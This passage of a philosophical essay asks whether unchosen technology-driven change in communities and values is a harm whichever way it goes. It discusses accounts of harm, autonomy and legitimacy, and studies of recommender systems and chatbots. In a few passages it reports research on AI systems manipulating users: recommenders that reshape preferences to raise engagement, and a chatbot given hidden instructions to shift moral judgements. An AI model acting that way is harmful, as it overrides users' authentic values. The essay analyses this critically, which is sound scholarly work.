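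But the setback must also be wrongful, so someone must have breached an obligation to her. If the town breached no obligation by staying silent, there is no harm in Feinberg's sense, however much she would have liked a vote. If residents had a right to a say, breaching that right is a harm under Smuha's wider definition, even if nobody's life is worse for it. The argument then depends entirely on whether the right exists, and calling the breach a harm adds no further reason to object to it.

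Seana Shiffrin, a philosopher who has written on whether creating a child can harm it, defines harm without comparing someone's condition to an alternative. On her later view, as Rabenberg reports it, a harm is a condition so foreign to someone that there is "a substantial clash or a severe gulf" between it and that person's will. A case in MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching handout *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’* shows the appeal of such a view. Jimmy has a painful, untreatable condition that he could not have been born without. He could not have had a healthier life instead, so it is hard to count his condition as a harm on the comparative account. On Shiffrin's account, it is a harm because he must endure something his will opposes.

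In the drifting town, people eat lunch together and like it, so the new life doesn't clash with their wills. In a real town, someone would hate it and would be harmed on Shiffrin's account. But that person would have the same complaint in the debating town after losing the vote, so on this account the harm to them is the same whether or not the town chose the change.

A defender might locate the gulf in how the change arrived, since the residents did not choose the shape their lives took. But Shiffrin's definition requires a severe gulf, and an unchosen condition can suit someone perfectly well. Most of what shapes a life is unchosen. Nobody chooses their first language or the century they are born in, and few people experience either as an alien force.

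### Harm to the town itself

Perhaps the drift harms the town without harming any resident. Smuha distinguishes harm to an individual, harm to a collective and harm to a society. Suppose the police use a facial recognition system that is biased against people of colour. A man it discriminates against suffers individual harm, and the harms to everyone in his position add up to collective harm. Smuha thinks there is societal harm as well, because people of every colour, including those the system never scans, have an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. She gives similar examples for democracy, where manipulating some voters also affects the others, and for the rule of law, where officials may rely on automated decisions they cannot assess.

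Her reasons why individual complaints miss such harm fit the railway example well. People may not know they have been affected, or each person's loss may be too small to be worth pursuing, as it was when the first commuter left the train. People may also accept a practice because they personally gain from it, as each household did when it bought the equipment, even though everyone else has to live with the result.

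These are good reasons to look beyond individual complaints when the total effect is bad. If the total effect is good, we can call the change a harm only if it damages some societal interest despite being welcome. That interest can't be equality, because a technology might increase equality without anyone debating it. The obvious candidate is a society's interest in deciding its own course.

It isn't clear that a society can have this interest apart from its members. Smuha describes the interest in equality as one that individuals share whether or not the system affects them. That makes it an individual interest in what kind of society one lives in, and damage to it should appear somewhere in the members' lives. A defender of separate societal interests can point to groups that do seem to have interests of their own. If a university lost its independence to a generous donor while every lecturer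 got a pay rise, it would be natural to say that the donor had harmed the university. But a university has a founding purpose against which to judge the loss. A commuter town is made up of people who happen to live near the same station, and it would take some argument to show that the town has a purpose its residents don't.

Writers on AI policy usually define harm to society as change for the worse. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) sorts the risks described in 86 documents into 13 categories. One category is irreversible change to social structures, cultural norms and human relationships, but its description covers only "profound negative" changes. *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis from Kommerskollegium, Sweden's National Board of Trade, identifies a gap in European Union rules, which deal with technical risks, illegal content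 and harm to individuals but miss the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems. That gap could matter a great deal if the effects are bad, but it gives no reason to count a welcome effect as a harm.

### Children who would not have been born

The comparisons so far have involved the same residents living through two different histories, but their children would not be the same people in both. Jeff McMahan explains in *Compensation for Wrongful Life* that if parents had conceived at a different time, the child would have developed from different gametes and so would have been a different child. Home working changes when couples are in the house together, and so would a debate that delayed the equipment by two winters. Within a few years, most of the babies in the drifting town would probably not exist if the town had debated first. The Indian women who left longer gaps between births after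 cable arrived must also have had different children than they otherwise would have.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit made this problem famous. As Matthew Hanser reports in *Harming and Procreating*, Parfit argued that a choice does not harm someone, in a morally relevant sense, if her life is worth living and she would not have existed had the choice gone otherwise. A girl born in the drifting town in its tenth year has a well-being of 75. In the history where the town debated, she doesn't exist, so she has no level of well-being, not even zero, to compare with 75. The same problem arises in the mirror town, where a girl born in the tenth year is at 45. Her life is worth living and she would not have existed without the drift, so on Parfit's view the drift did not harm her, even though her town has gone downhill.

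Many people find that hard to believe about the mirror town. *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* lists non-identity in its abstract as one of five serious objections to the account. This objection somewhat helps the direction-neutral claim, because if the account misses harm where something has plainly gone wrong, its failure to find harm in the better town is weaker evidence that there is none.

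The proposed repairs, though, do little to show that anyone is harmed in the better town. One is the non-comparative account, on which an event harms a person if it causes her to be in a bad state. Gardner (2014), in *A Defense of the Harm-Based Solution to the Non-Identity Problem*, describes it as one way to justify the view that creating people can harm them even when their lives are well worth living. It might cover the girl at 45, if her loneliness counts as a bad state, but it doesn't cover the girl at 75, who is not in a bad state.

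Hanser discusses a more promising idea, using Parfit's example of a risky energy policy that exposes people to radiation long afterwards. Those people would not have existed under a safer policy. But the exposure happens to them once they exist, and whoever chose the policy may be connected to that injury in the right way to have harmed them. A defender of the direction-neutral claim could argue similarly that the girl in the drifting town, at sixteen, lives under arrangements she had no part in choosing, and that this is a fact about her own life, whatever brought her into existence.

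The same is true of every sixteen-year-old in the debating town, whose parents voted before she was born. She may be better off in one way, if the town still holds meetings and will let her reopen the question. It then matters little to her whether anyone debated the arrangements at the start, as long as she can challenge them now. Only people who were alive and old enough to attend a debate at the time can complain that they were denied one, and if the change lasts, all of them will eventually die.

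### Whose values give the score

The figure of 75 is also hard to interpret, because the townspeople's old and new values might give different scores. Krister Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, starts with a philosopher who must choose between a post in Oxford and a career as a folk fiddler in Sweden. He will come to prefer whichever life he takes up. In another of Bykvist's examples, someone knows that she will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she stays single.

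In such cases, Bykvist gives a person's attitude to a life a positive number if she favours it, a negative number if she disfavours it and zero if she is indifferent. The table applies this method to three possible residents of the drifting town. Each entry gives the resident's attitude to the commuting life, then to life at home. The figures for the resident who misses the train are Bykvist's own, from an abstract example.

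| Resident | By the values of a commuter | By the values of a home worker | Each life by the values she holds while living it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comes to love whichever life she has | 6 to 2: worse | −1 to 9: better | 6 to 9: better |
| Misses the train but likes her life at home | 0 to −2: worse | 8 to 6: worse | 0 to 6: better |
| Gains a better life and higher standards | 6 to 9: better | 1 to 4: better | 6 to 4: worse |

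Judging a change by people's earlier values prevents approval that the change itself produced from counting in its favor, but it also disregards the values they hold now. A villager who accepted wife beating before cable television came, and rejects it now, could not count her new view as part of the improvement. Bykvist objects that a theory of well-being based on the values of only one version of a person is insensitive to how that person has really changed. If someone would detest a life while living it, it seems irrelevant that another version of her would have liked it.

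Judging by whatever values people end up with has a different fault. By that standard, whichever life the philosopher chooses, Oxford or fiddling in Sweden, is the better one. He would have to know what he is going to do before he could work out what he ought to do, and Bykvist argues that by then he would have nothing left to deliberate about. Similarly, the residents of a town that drifted into home working and those of a town that voted it down might all be pleased with the outcome fifteen years later, but their satisfaction would not show which group had the better life.

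Bykvist's solution is to let each possible self judge only the life she leads, and then compare the strength of the two attitudes. The resident who misses the train shows why he prefers this solution. On a simple theory, a life is good for someone if she favours it while living it. The resident's attitude is 6 towards home life when she lives it and 0 towards commuting when she commutes, so home life is good for her and commuting is not. But she would prefer commuting whichever life she had, and it seems natural that a life someone prefers in every circumstance must be better for her. These two principles contradict each other, and Bykvist rejects the second. It follows that a change can benefit people who would vote against it both before and after it happens.

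The resident whose standards have risen is a problem for this rule. Her life has improved by both her old values and her new ones. But because she now expects more, she favours her better life less than she used to favour the worse one, so under the rule she is worse off. This could easily happen to a woman who gains some independence and learns from television how much more other women have. Bykvist accepts this implication in principle when he gives up the idea that a life preferred in every circumstance must be better. Others may see it as a reason to keep that idea and give up the rule.

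The rule also assumes that people's attitudes to their lives are rational, autonomous and authentic, and that the lives being compared are equally worth having apart from those attitudes. Without these conditions, a device that made people love convenience and forget their friends would count as a benefit if they loved convenience strongly enough. Their love of convenience might be what philosophers call an adaptive preference, formed by adjusting their wishes to what was available.

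Bykvist thinks informed reflection would sometimes lead the commuter and the home worker to agree. Full information does not guarantee agreement, though, because what people want when fully informed still depends on their characters. A person may want to be married only on condition that she will still want it once she is, so learning that she won't is enough to change her mind. Ideals usually don't come with that condition. Someone who values honesty wants to be honest in future even if she will by then have become a liar who is happy to lie. Likewise, a commuter who thinks that long hours and a good salary are part of a serious life may take the news that she will stop thinking so as a warning. If we define reflective values as those of someone who cares only about what is really worth wanting, then the standard is what is worth wanting, and people's reflection on it plays no part.

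Reflection may also have no natural stopping point. In a paper on welfare, Voorhoeve argues that people care which preferences they have, and that their views about which preferences are good to have can change too. A home worker may be glad to have become someone who enjoys long lunches, but fifteen years at home could have produced the gladness as well as the enjoyment.

Someone whose values change can combine the values of their different selves instead of choosing one self's. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Richard Pettigrew asks how someone should make a decision that will change what they value. He wrote the book after a long time trying to decide whether to adopt a child, as he recalls in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*. His answer is to treat himself as a group of selves with different values who together make up one person.

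A weighted average is a simple way to represent this. For the resident who comes to love whichever life she has, home life scores higher than commuting unless the values she would have as a commuter get more than five-sevenths of the weight. A theory of this sort has to justify the weights. It is also harder to apply in practice to the town than to Pettigrew, who is one man making one decision, because nobody in a drift is in a position to weigh the old values against the new ones on the town's behalf.

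People's approval of a change afterwards looks even less reliable when somebody has steered it. Nudges steer people's decisions without forcing them. In a paper on nudges, Pettigrew discusses L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein's worry that someone may later judge a nudge legitimate only because it changed her values.

All this makes it harder to say whether a change is for the better. But it does not make drifting worse than debating, because the example stipulates that both towns end up with the same new values. Unlike the drifters, the debaters had a chance, while they still held their old values, to agree to a course that would change them. This resembles consent, and people can object to a lack of consent without claiming that it left them worse off.

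### Wrongs that leave no trace

Suppose a stranger lets himself into a house while the owner is out, naps in her bed and leaves everything as he found it. She never finds out. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein uses this and similar cases to challenge John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which the state may restrict people's conduct only to prevent harm to others. In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), he argues that the principle, read narrowly, cannot account for a familiar class of wrongs that most liberals would want to prohibit. He proposes replacing it with a sovereignty principle, based on each person's independence from others.

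The owner has lost nothing by any of the standards considered so far. Her well-being is the same as it would have been, and she is not in a painful state. He wronged her by using her house without asking. It would still have been trespass if he had fixed a dripping tap before he left, so the wrong does not depend on whether he left the house better or worse. The theories of harm could not supply an objection that holds in both cases.

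Some philosophers would put wrongs first in any case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* describes legal moralists, who think wrongdoing is itself a reason for the law to step in. One of them, Michael Moore, holds that people care about harm to victims who did not consent because causing it breaches a moral obligation. He allows other considerations, such as liberty and privacy, to outweigh a wrong in legislation. So a person could think the drifting town's residents were wronged and still oppose any law requiring public debate before every new gadget.

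In the trespass case, an intruder uses something over which the owner clearly has authority. A drift may lack both an intruder and such clear authority. The firm that planned all along to empty the commuter trains is comparable to the intruder, at least if it concealed its plan. So is the chatbot study in which hidden instructions steered people's moral judgements, if we imagine it without the participants' consent. In such cases, somebody treats other people's lives or convictions as material to work on without permission, which is wrong even if it is done skilfully or has a good result.

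When nobody steers a drift, there is no obvious trespasser. No resident owns her neighbours' lunch habits or their use of the morning train, so nobody trespasses on her by changing them. Ripstein's principle may even favour the people whose choices cause the drift, because it protects a sphere in which people answer only to themselves, and buying equipment for one's own house would normally fall within it. Anyone who claims that an unsteered drift wrongs someone has to show that the residents have joint authority over the shape of their common life, similar to an owner's authority over her house.

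Harmless wrongs therefore support the claim that unchosen change wrongs people whichever way it goes, most clearly when an identifiable party caused the change without asking them. They do not support the claim that such change always leaves people worse off overall. The more modest claim, that it harms people in one respect, still depends on whether having a say is good for them in itself.

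## Personal autonomy and values acquired without reflection

Fifteen years at home changed what a resident of the drifting town cares about without her ever deciding that they should, so she may have lacked a say over her own values as well as over the town. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguishes freedom, the ability to act without constraint, from autonomy, which concerns whether the desires and values that move a person are independent and authentically hers. The resident is free because nobody stops her from doing what she wants, but whether she is autonomous depends on where her wants came from.

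Autonomy may supply the harm in one respect that the direction-neutral claim needs. The argument runs as follows:

- People have an interest in governing their own values.
- A person governs a value only if she acquired it in a way that engaged her reasons.
- Technology often changes people's values without engaging their reasons.
- Such a change sets back the interest in governing one's values, even when the new values are better.

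If all this is true, technology often harms people in one respect by changing their values, whichever way the values go.

The claim that unchosen change is a harm whichever way it goes has to rest on an interest in self-government for its own sake. If self-government mattered only because it led people to better values, they would lose nothing by drifting into better values without it. A man might have a stroke and wake up more patient and generous, and both he and his family might prefer him this way. Many people would still feel that he had a stake in the change but no say in it. If they are right, a change can improve a person's values and still harm him. A defender of the claim then has to show that technology changes people's values in a similar way to the stroke.

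The argument also applies only where individuals' values change. Nickel (2025), in *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change*, cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's account, in which a society's values can change through redistribution among its members, as well as through people acquiring or abandoning them. If the keenest commuters sell their houses to families who like long lunches, the town's values change even though no individual's values have changed.

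### Tests for a value of one's own

The philosopher Jon Elster's best-known example of what he called adaptive preference formation is the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Such preferences are a problem for any theory that judges a society by how well it satisfies people's wants, because the theory would count the fox as no worse off without the grapes. Elster contrasted this with character planning, in which someone who knows she can't have a thing deliberately trains herself to care less about it. The two processes may produce the same desire, but only the fox's autonomy suffers. One possible explanation is that the cause of his preference has to stay hidden from him. If he admitted that he called the grapes sour because they were out of reach, he would find it hard to go on believing it.

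Some of the town's new opinions may be sour grapes. A man who can no longer take the train may have persuaded himself that office life was always shallow. But a woman who has discovered that she likes her neighbours has not adjusted her wishes to fit fewer options. One way to tell the two cases apart is to imagine the train coming back at the old fare. The man would probably want to return to the office, while the woman would stay at home. She can also know how she came to value lunch and still value it. Elster's idea therefore applies to resignation, which is probably common in the town where life got worse, but not to most of what happened in the town where it got better.

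John Christman, a philosopher of autonomy, proposed a more general test based on a desire's history, which Mele quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*. Under this test, a person is autonomous relative to a desire if she did not resist its development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention. Her lack of resistance must not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be at least minimally rational. In a later version, Christman asks whether she would feel alienated from a trait, meaning that she could not fit it into an acceptable story of her life.

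This test does not require her to have thought about the change at the time. Suppose the resident would have let the empty trains and the lunches continue even if she had noticed how they were changing her priorities. By Christman's standard, she is then autonomous with respect to her new values, though she drifted into them. By contrast, an Indian villager who thought a husband entitled to hit his wife might well have resisted if he had noticed that television was changing his opinion. If so, the test implies that he is not autonomous with respect to his new, better view. A defender of the direction-neutral claim can accept this and add that the loss of autonomy was worth it. But under this test some improvements involve such a loss and others do not, so the test does not show that unchosen change is harmful whichever way it goes.

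Ullmann-Margalit's mid-1980s essay *Opting* compares ways of going through a change that transforms a person's beliefs and desires. Someone opts when she faces an irreversible change of this kind and knows that it is momentous and that she has a real choice. The option she rejects remains a standard by which she judges how her life has gone. Edward VIII, who gave up the British throne to marry, is one example. A convert knows that the change is momentous but feels that he has no choice. Someone who drifts knows that she is making decisions but does not realise that any of them is big, and she can see only in retrospect that a series of small steps fixed the shape of her life. Ullmann-Margalit cites research by Irving Janis and Leon Mann suggesting that people sometimes drift into marriages and careers, and that some lawbreakers enter crime without ever deciding to.

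The households that bought video equipment fit the description of drifting, but it is less clear that they lost much by not opting. Ullmann-Margalit argues that a person who opts cannot choose rationally in the usual sense, because she has to judge by her present beliefs and desires, while the choice will replace them with others she cannot foresee. She suggests breaking the decision into small reversible steps, such as living with someone before marrying them. From outside, this looks just like drifting, but the cautious person knows where the steps may lead. Ullmann-Margalit's drifter takes all the steps herself. In the town, even knowing where they might lead would have been of limited use, because a resident who saw at once that the equipment would change her life could not have stopped her neighbours from buying it.

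Nora Ammann, a researcher on AI alignment, has proposed criteria for legitimate value change. She judges legitimacy by how values change, not by whether the new values are good. Her three examples all end with someone devoted to jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something in jazz and listens to it for weeks until he loves it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs on its members. Finley's video feed fills with jazz, and within weeks Finley is obsessed. Ammann asks how far each person directed the process and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel's change is legitimate and Elsa's is not. Finley's falls in between because nobody used coercion, but the feed served a company's interests and may have made it harder to stop watching. Ammann presents these criteria as provisional. She also objects to technology that prevents legitimate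 change.

A drifting resident most resembles Finley. Nothing clouded her judgement, but she did not set out to change, and she could not halt the process once the trains had stopped. One objection is that being unable to stop does not always matter. A person may want to cross a rope bridge even though it is dangerous to pause on it, and be glad afterwards that she crossed. Ammann concedes that the criteria will sometimes rule out good changes, and would refuse to press even a button that made everyone in the world peaceful unless people could somehow back out, on the grounds that abandoning legitimacy risks much worse outcomes. That is a sensible reason for a general rule, but it does not show that pressing the button would harm the people it made peaceful.

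### Upbringing, language and fashion

Almost nobody gets their earliest values by weighing reasons. A three-year-old learns to share because his parents insist. When he is old enough to ask whether sharing is right, he answers with other values his parents taught him. If he governs a value only when reasons led him to it, he must also have reached the values behind those reasons that way, and so on back to an age when he could not reason. Taken literally, this requirement means that nobody governs any of their values, so technology cannot deprive anyone of that control.

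The requirement looks even stranger when applied to language. A child can't decline to learn her first language, and with it she learns whom to address formally and which words are insults. Yet she could hardly weigh reasons without a language, so it would be perverse to call learning one a setback to her autonomy.

Fashion changes the tastes of adults, who could reason about it but mostly don't. People find wide trousers absurd and two years later find them handsome, without having heard any argument for them. Few would say this had harmed them even slightly, though perhaps only because the taste is shallow and easy to ignore. A defender of the view that acquiring values without reflection is a harm could limit it to values that organise a life, such as how much work matters compared with friends. But upbringing would still be a counterexample, because it shapes those values more than anything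 else does.

The autonomy argument works better if it is limited to cases where a new value displaces one that the person had worked out for herself. A small child has no such value to lose. A commuter who has thought hard about why a serious life involves long hours does have one, and she suffers a loss if it fades because the trains stop. Most of the town's commuters probably adopted that life without reflection, as their parents did, so on this version only those who had reflected on it lose something.

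The defender could instead adopt Christman's hypothetical test, which counts a value as self-governed if the person would have accepted how she came by it. Most people's upbringing would pass, and so would a welcome drift in values. Requiring actual reasoning would bring back the problem of the three-year-old. It would, however, answer the objection that a person who would have agreed has not governed anything, just as a parliament that would have passed a law has not legislated.

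Another test is whether a process strengthens or weakens someone's ability to reflect. Good parents build that ability while they instil values, and cults damage it. By this standard, a device harms people if it makes them worse at examining their lives and benefits them if it makes them better at it. This seems right, but the harm then depends on what the device does rather than on whether people chose it. A town could debate a device and still vote for one that dulled its residents' judgement.

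### Approval, revision and the missing manipulator

*Big Decisions* (Ullmann-Margalit 2006) describes, in a note, a man who hesitates to have children because parenthood has made all his friends boring. He has a child, becomes boring too, and is happy. Ullmann-Margalit asks how, and on whose behalf, anyone could assess whether he chose rightly. A natural reply to the autonomy argument is that he has no complaint, because he now approves of the person he has become.

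Such approval is better evidence when nobody steered the change, although even then resignation can produce contentment. In *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, Killmister argues that theories of autonomy based on endorsement struggle with cases of what she calls "authentic alienation", and that there are two forms of endorsement, both of which contribute to autonomy. A resident might judge that her new priorities are sound and still feel alienated from them.

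Another reply is that people can revise their values later, as adults do when they leave the religion of their childhood. This applies only partly to drift. The resident can decide that long hours were worth it after all, but she can't bring back the train. She still has authority over her values but has lost the means to live by some of them. Because the autonomy argument concerns only the values, the reply is fairly good. But a value that nobody can act on tends to fade, for much the same reason that the fox's appetite did.

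The clearest violations of autonomy involve a manipulator, such as Elsa's cult or the researchers who gave a chatbot hidden instructions to shift people's moral judgements. Impersonal drift has no manipulator, so nobody can be accused of wronging the residents. But if the man who had the stroke was harmed, the residents could be harmed without a manipulator too. They differ from him because their lives gave them reasons to change their values. They ate lunch with their neighbours, found that they enjoyed it and thought again about their salaries. Similarly, Indian villagers who watched women running their own affairs on television learned something relevant to their beliefs about women. These were reasons even though they came after the purchase.

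The premise that technology bypasses people's reasons is therefore too broad. It fits a feed that people find hard to stop scrolling better than it fits a lunch table. How often technology does this is an empirical question, and researchers have begun to look for ways to measure it.

### A penalty for shifting preferences

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or products to show each user. Designers usually judge it by engagement, roughly how much users click and watch. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that a system could completely overwrite someone's preferences and still score well, as long as she stayed engaged. A system that plans for long-term engagement even has an incentive to give people preferences that are easier to satisfy.

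Their proposal compares the preferences a user develops under the recommender with those she would have had under some baseline they call "safe". The size of the shift is

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the item she picks at time $t$, $u_t$ is her preferences at that time, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is her preferences under the baseline. Multiplying an item by a set of preferences gives its value to someone with those preferences, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance. The formula measures how much more she values what she picked than she would have valued it without the shift.

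Suppose a woman values gardening videos at 3 and political videos at 1. A recommender shows her only political videos for three evenings, and she comes to value them at 2, then 4, then 6, for a total engagement of 12. The same videos are worth 3 by her initial preferences, so the shift is 12 − 3 = 9. If her interest in politics would have grown to 1, 2 and 3 anyway, the videos are worth 6 by that baseline, and the shift is 12 − 6 = 6. Showing her gardening videos on all three evenings would have left her tastes alone and produced an engagement of 9.

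A system that maximises engagement chooses politics, which scores 12, over gardening, which scores 9. Carroll and colleagues instead train the system on engagement plus the value of the same items under each baseline. With equal weights, politics scores 12 + 3 + 6 = 21 and gardening scores 9 + 9 + 9 = 27, so the system chooses gardening.

They tested the method on simulated users who all started with similar preferences. The table gives average totals for three of their recommenders.

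| Recommender | Engagement | Same items by initial preferences | Same items by preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Seeks long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Seeks long-term engagement, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-term system got the most engagement by changing users' tastes so much that their original selves would have given its choices a slightly negative value. The penalty reduced that engagement by about 30 per cent. These figures assume full knowledge of how users' preferences change. When Carroll and colleagues trained the systems on a model learned from past choices, the penalised one still had a far higher sum, 15.52 against 3.36. But they built the simulation so that manipulation would increase engagement, and they acknowledge that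 the results may not apply to real people, whose preferences change in more complicated ways.

Choosing the baseline is the hard part. Using initial preferences treats every change of mind as suspect, and Carroll and colleagues do not want a system that tries to keep people as they are. Ideally, they would compare users with people who could see all the available content and fully control how their preferences developed. Since no such people exist, they use a recommender that picks at random. In their simulation, users' tastes also drifted under random recommendations, but towards the region opposite the one the engagement-seeking systems favoured. Random selection also preserves any slant in the available content.

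It's hard to say what the town's equivalent of the random recommender would be. Without the video equipment, residents would have kept commuting, which had been shaping their values for years.

The penalty does not depend on the direction of a shift, so every number in the example would be the same if the political videos had rid the woman of a prejudice. Carroll and colleagues treat a large shift as a reason to investigate, and do not conclude that losing the prejudice would have harmed her. They accept that their method will penalise some safe systems.

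### Authentic values in chatbot conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for lost autonomy in 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with the chatbot Claude over a week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, AI models read and rated the conversations. More than 95 per cent of the ratings in a validation set fell within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

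They define a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, her value judgements less authentic or her actions less in line with her values. Values here are deep guiding principles that each person has to discover for herself. An AI system that substitutes its own judgements for hers risks disempowering her "however well-intentioned" it is. One of their examples is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. Her judgement is inauthentic if a chatbot subtly pressures her into putting either economic needs or the forest first, so their view of the individual case is close to direction-neutral.

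Transcripts rarely show someone's authentic values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For value judgements, they looked for users handing moral questions to the chatbot, for instance by asking it whether they were good people. Severe potential was rare, and the most common kind, potential for distorted beliefs about reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer, though each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1 per cent of those about software.

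Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had been realised, such as a user returning to say that a message the chatbot wrote for her "wasn't me". They found distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, distorted actions in 0.018 per cent, and no realised distortion of value judgements. They warn that people who regret a conversation may never come back to mention it. Someone whose values have really changed may also welcome the change afterwards, and a search for regret will miss it.

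Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential. Sharma and colleagues suggest that short-term approval may conflict with people's longer-term interests, but they allow that many people may like to defer. Among conversations with user feedback, such potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the kind of people who leave feedback may have changed.

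These rates are not evidence that chatbots often override people's values, at least not in ways that show within a single conversation. Detecting slower changes would require comparing people's values over years, and the researchers would then have to decide which values were authentic. If a woman has worked at home for fifteen years, for example, they could not tell from her transcripts whether her old respect for long hours or her present fondness for lunch was the authentic value.

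## Legitimacy and collective self-government

A woman who has worked at home for fifteen years may be quite sure that her values are her own and still object that the trains have stopped running and nobody asked her first. Her complaint is political, because it concerns how people who must live under the same arrangements should decide on them.

One could argue from legitimacy that this complaint describes a harm. The argument is that arrangements that bind everyone and are hard to escape need a justification, and only public reasoning among the people they bind can supply it. Large technologies create such arrangements, as laws do. A technology that transforms a society without public deliberation therefore lacks this justification, which harms the people who live with the technology even if they enjoy the results. The claims about public reasoning and about technology have well-known defenders.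 It is harder to show that unchosen change needs justifying, and harder still to show that the missing justification harms anyone.

### Where legitimacy comes from

The French political theorist Bernard Manin gave an early statement of the deliberative view in a 1987 article, *On Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy*. Rousseau had held that a law is legitimate when it expresses the general will. Manin objected that people do not arrive at a political question with their minds made up. They have wishes, several of which conflict, and only a rough idea of what the options involve. They find out what they want partly by hearing other people argue. If nobody starts with a settled will, legitimacy has to come from the process in which people form their wills, rather than from adding those wills up. For Manin, a legitimate decision results from deliberation open to everyone and need not match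 what everyone wants.

Suppose that a week before the video equipment went on sale, a pollster had found that every resident of the drifting town liked the idea of working at home. The change would have been welcome beforehand, but on Manin's view the poll would do nothing to make it legitimate, because nobody had yet heard from the café owners by the station.

The American philosopher Joshua Cohen developed a similar view in *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989). He describes an ideal procedure in which free and equal participants give one another reasons, and he counts an outcome as legitimate if they could reach a free and reasoned agreement on it. Even under ideal conditions they may fail to agree, in which case they vote.

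If "could" is read hypothetically, the drifting town may well pass the test, since the debating town approved the same change. Someone who thinks unchosen change is harmful whichever way it goes needs a stricter reading, which requires actual public argument. One reason to prefer the stricter reading is that reasonable people could agree to many incompatible policies, so the hypothetical test doesn't settle which of them a government may impose. Another is that a would-be ruler can always claim to know what people would have agreed to. Cohen seems to require actual argument in a passage that Fabienne Peter quotes in *Deliberative Democracy*, where justification "proceeds through public argument and reasoning among equal citizens".

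However, the same passage applies legitimacy to basic institutions, which citizens regard as legitimate to the extent that they provide a framework for free public deliberation. The drifting town had a council and presumably a place to meet, and nobody stopped anyone from calling a meeting. It isn't obvious that a framework becomes illegitimate just because people don't use it.

The deliberative view also leaves open how many people have to take part. The philosopher Cristina Lafont points out that being deliberative and being democratic are different properties, so someone committed to both may, in the worst case, have to choose between them. The Danish panels were more deliberative than Graubünden's votes on the motor car, but less democratic.

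Other philosophers judge power by its results. On the simplest version of this view, a government rules rightfully if people's lives go better under it than they would under any available alternative. Someone who holds this view will think that a drift that improves life needs no further justification, and will object to the drift that closed the clubs only because of that loss.

David Estlund takes a position in between, which he calls epistemic proceduralism. He holds that a law gets its legitimacy from the procedure that produced it, but that the procedure must have some tendency to find good answers. A coin toss would not make a law legitimate even if it happened to pick the best policy. This view supports the critic of drift, because the commuters in the railway example made the same purchases whether the town gained or lost by them. A good outcome there was luck, which on Estlund's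 view does not make power legitimate.

Sociologists since Max Weber have mostly used "legitimacy" to mean something people believe. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, likewise defines it as a widespread belief, among those subject to a power, that its holders exercise it rightfully. Abiri's main example suggests that contentment does not guarantee this belief. Social media gave far more people the means to publish and organise, yet the public came to question why a handful of companies should set the rules for speech. Abiri also cites research on procedural justice, which finds that people accept even unwelcome decisions more readily when the authority gives them reasons they can follow. The drifting town's residents may like a service without believing in the provider's right to run it, since they may never have considered that anyone was in charge.

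Such beliefs can also be mistaken. A company that persuaded its users it had the right to reorganise their lives would have legitimacy in Abiri's sense, even if the users were wrong. The argument against drift needs a way to judge whether they were wrong, so it has to rely on a moral account of legitimacy, such as Manin's or Estlund's.

### Technologies as laws

Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, says that most reformers respond to the political problems of technology by seeking better laws about it. In their approach, experts predict the risks, economists price the side effects, and politicians share out the costs more fairly. Winner thinks this overlooks that technology itself "in a true sense is legislation", because systems of production, transport and energy now shape how people live more than ordinary politics does. He compares these systems to a constitution that grows piece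 by piece with hardly any discussion, as if the American founders had slept through the Philadelphia convention of 1787. He allows that people consent to the result, but only in the way they consent to eucalyptus trees growing in Australia.

Winner (1986), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, describes how researchers at the University of California developed a machine that harvests tomatoes in a single pass, and bred harder, less tasty tomatoes that could survive it. The machine cut costs by about five to seven dollars a ton, but its price of more than $50,000 made sense only for large growers. The number of growers fell from roughly 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while output rose. By the late 1970s, mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs.

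Two researchers who studied the controversy concluded that the tomato harvester's developers did not want to concentrate the industry. Winner thinks that neither "intended" nor "unintended" describes such a case well. Public agricultural research had favoured large firms for decades, so a new machine was likely to help them whatever the engineers intended. If the California legislature had passed a law to remove 85 per cent of the state's tomato growers, people would have expected a debate first.

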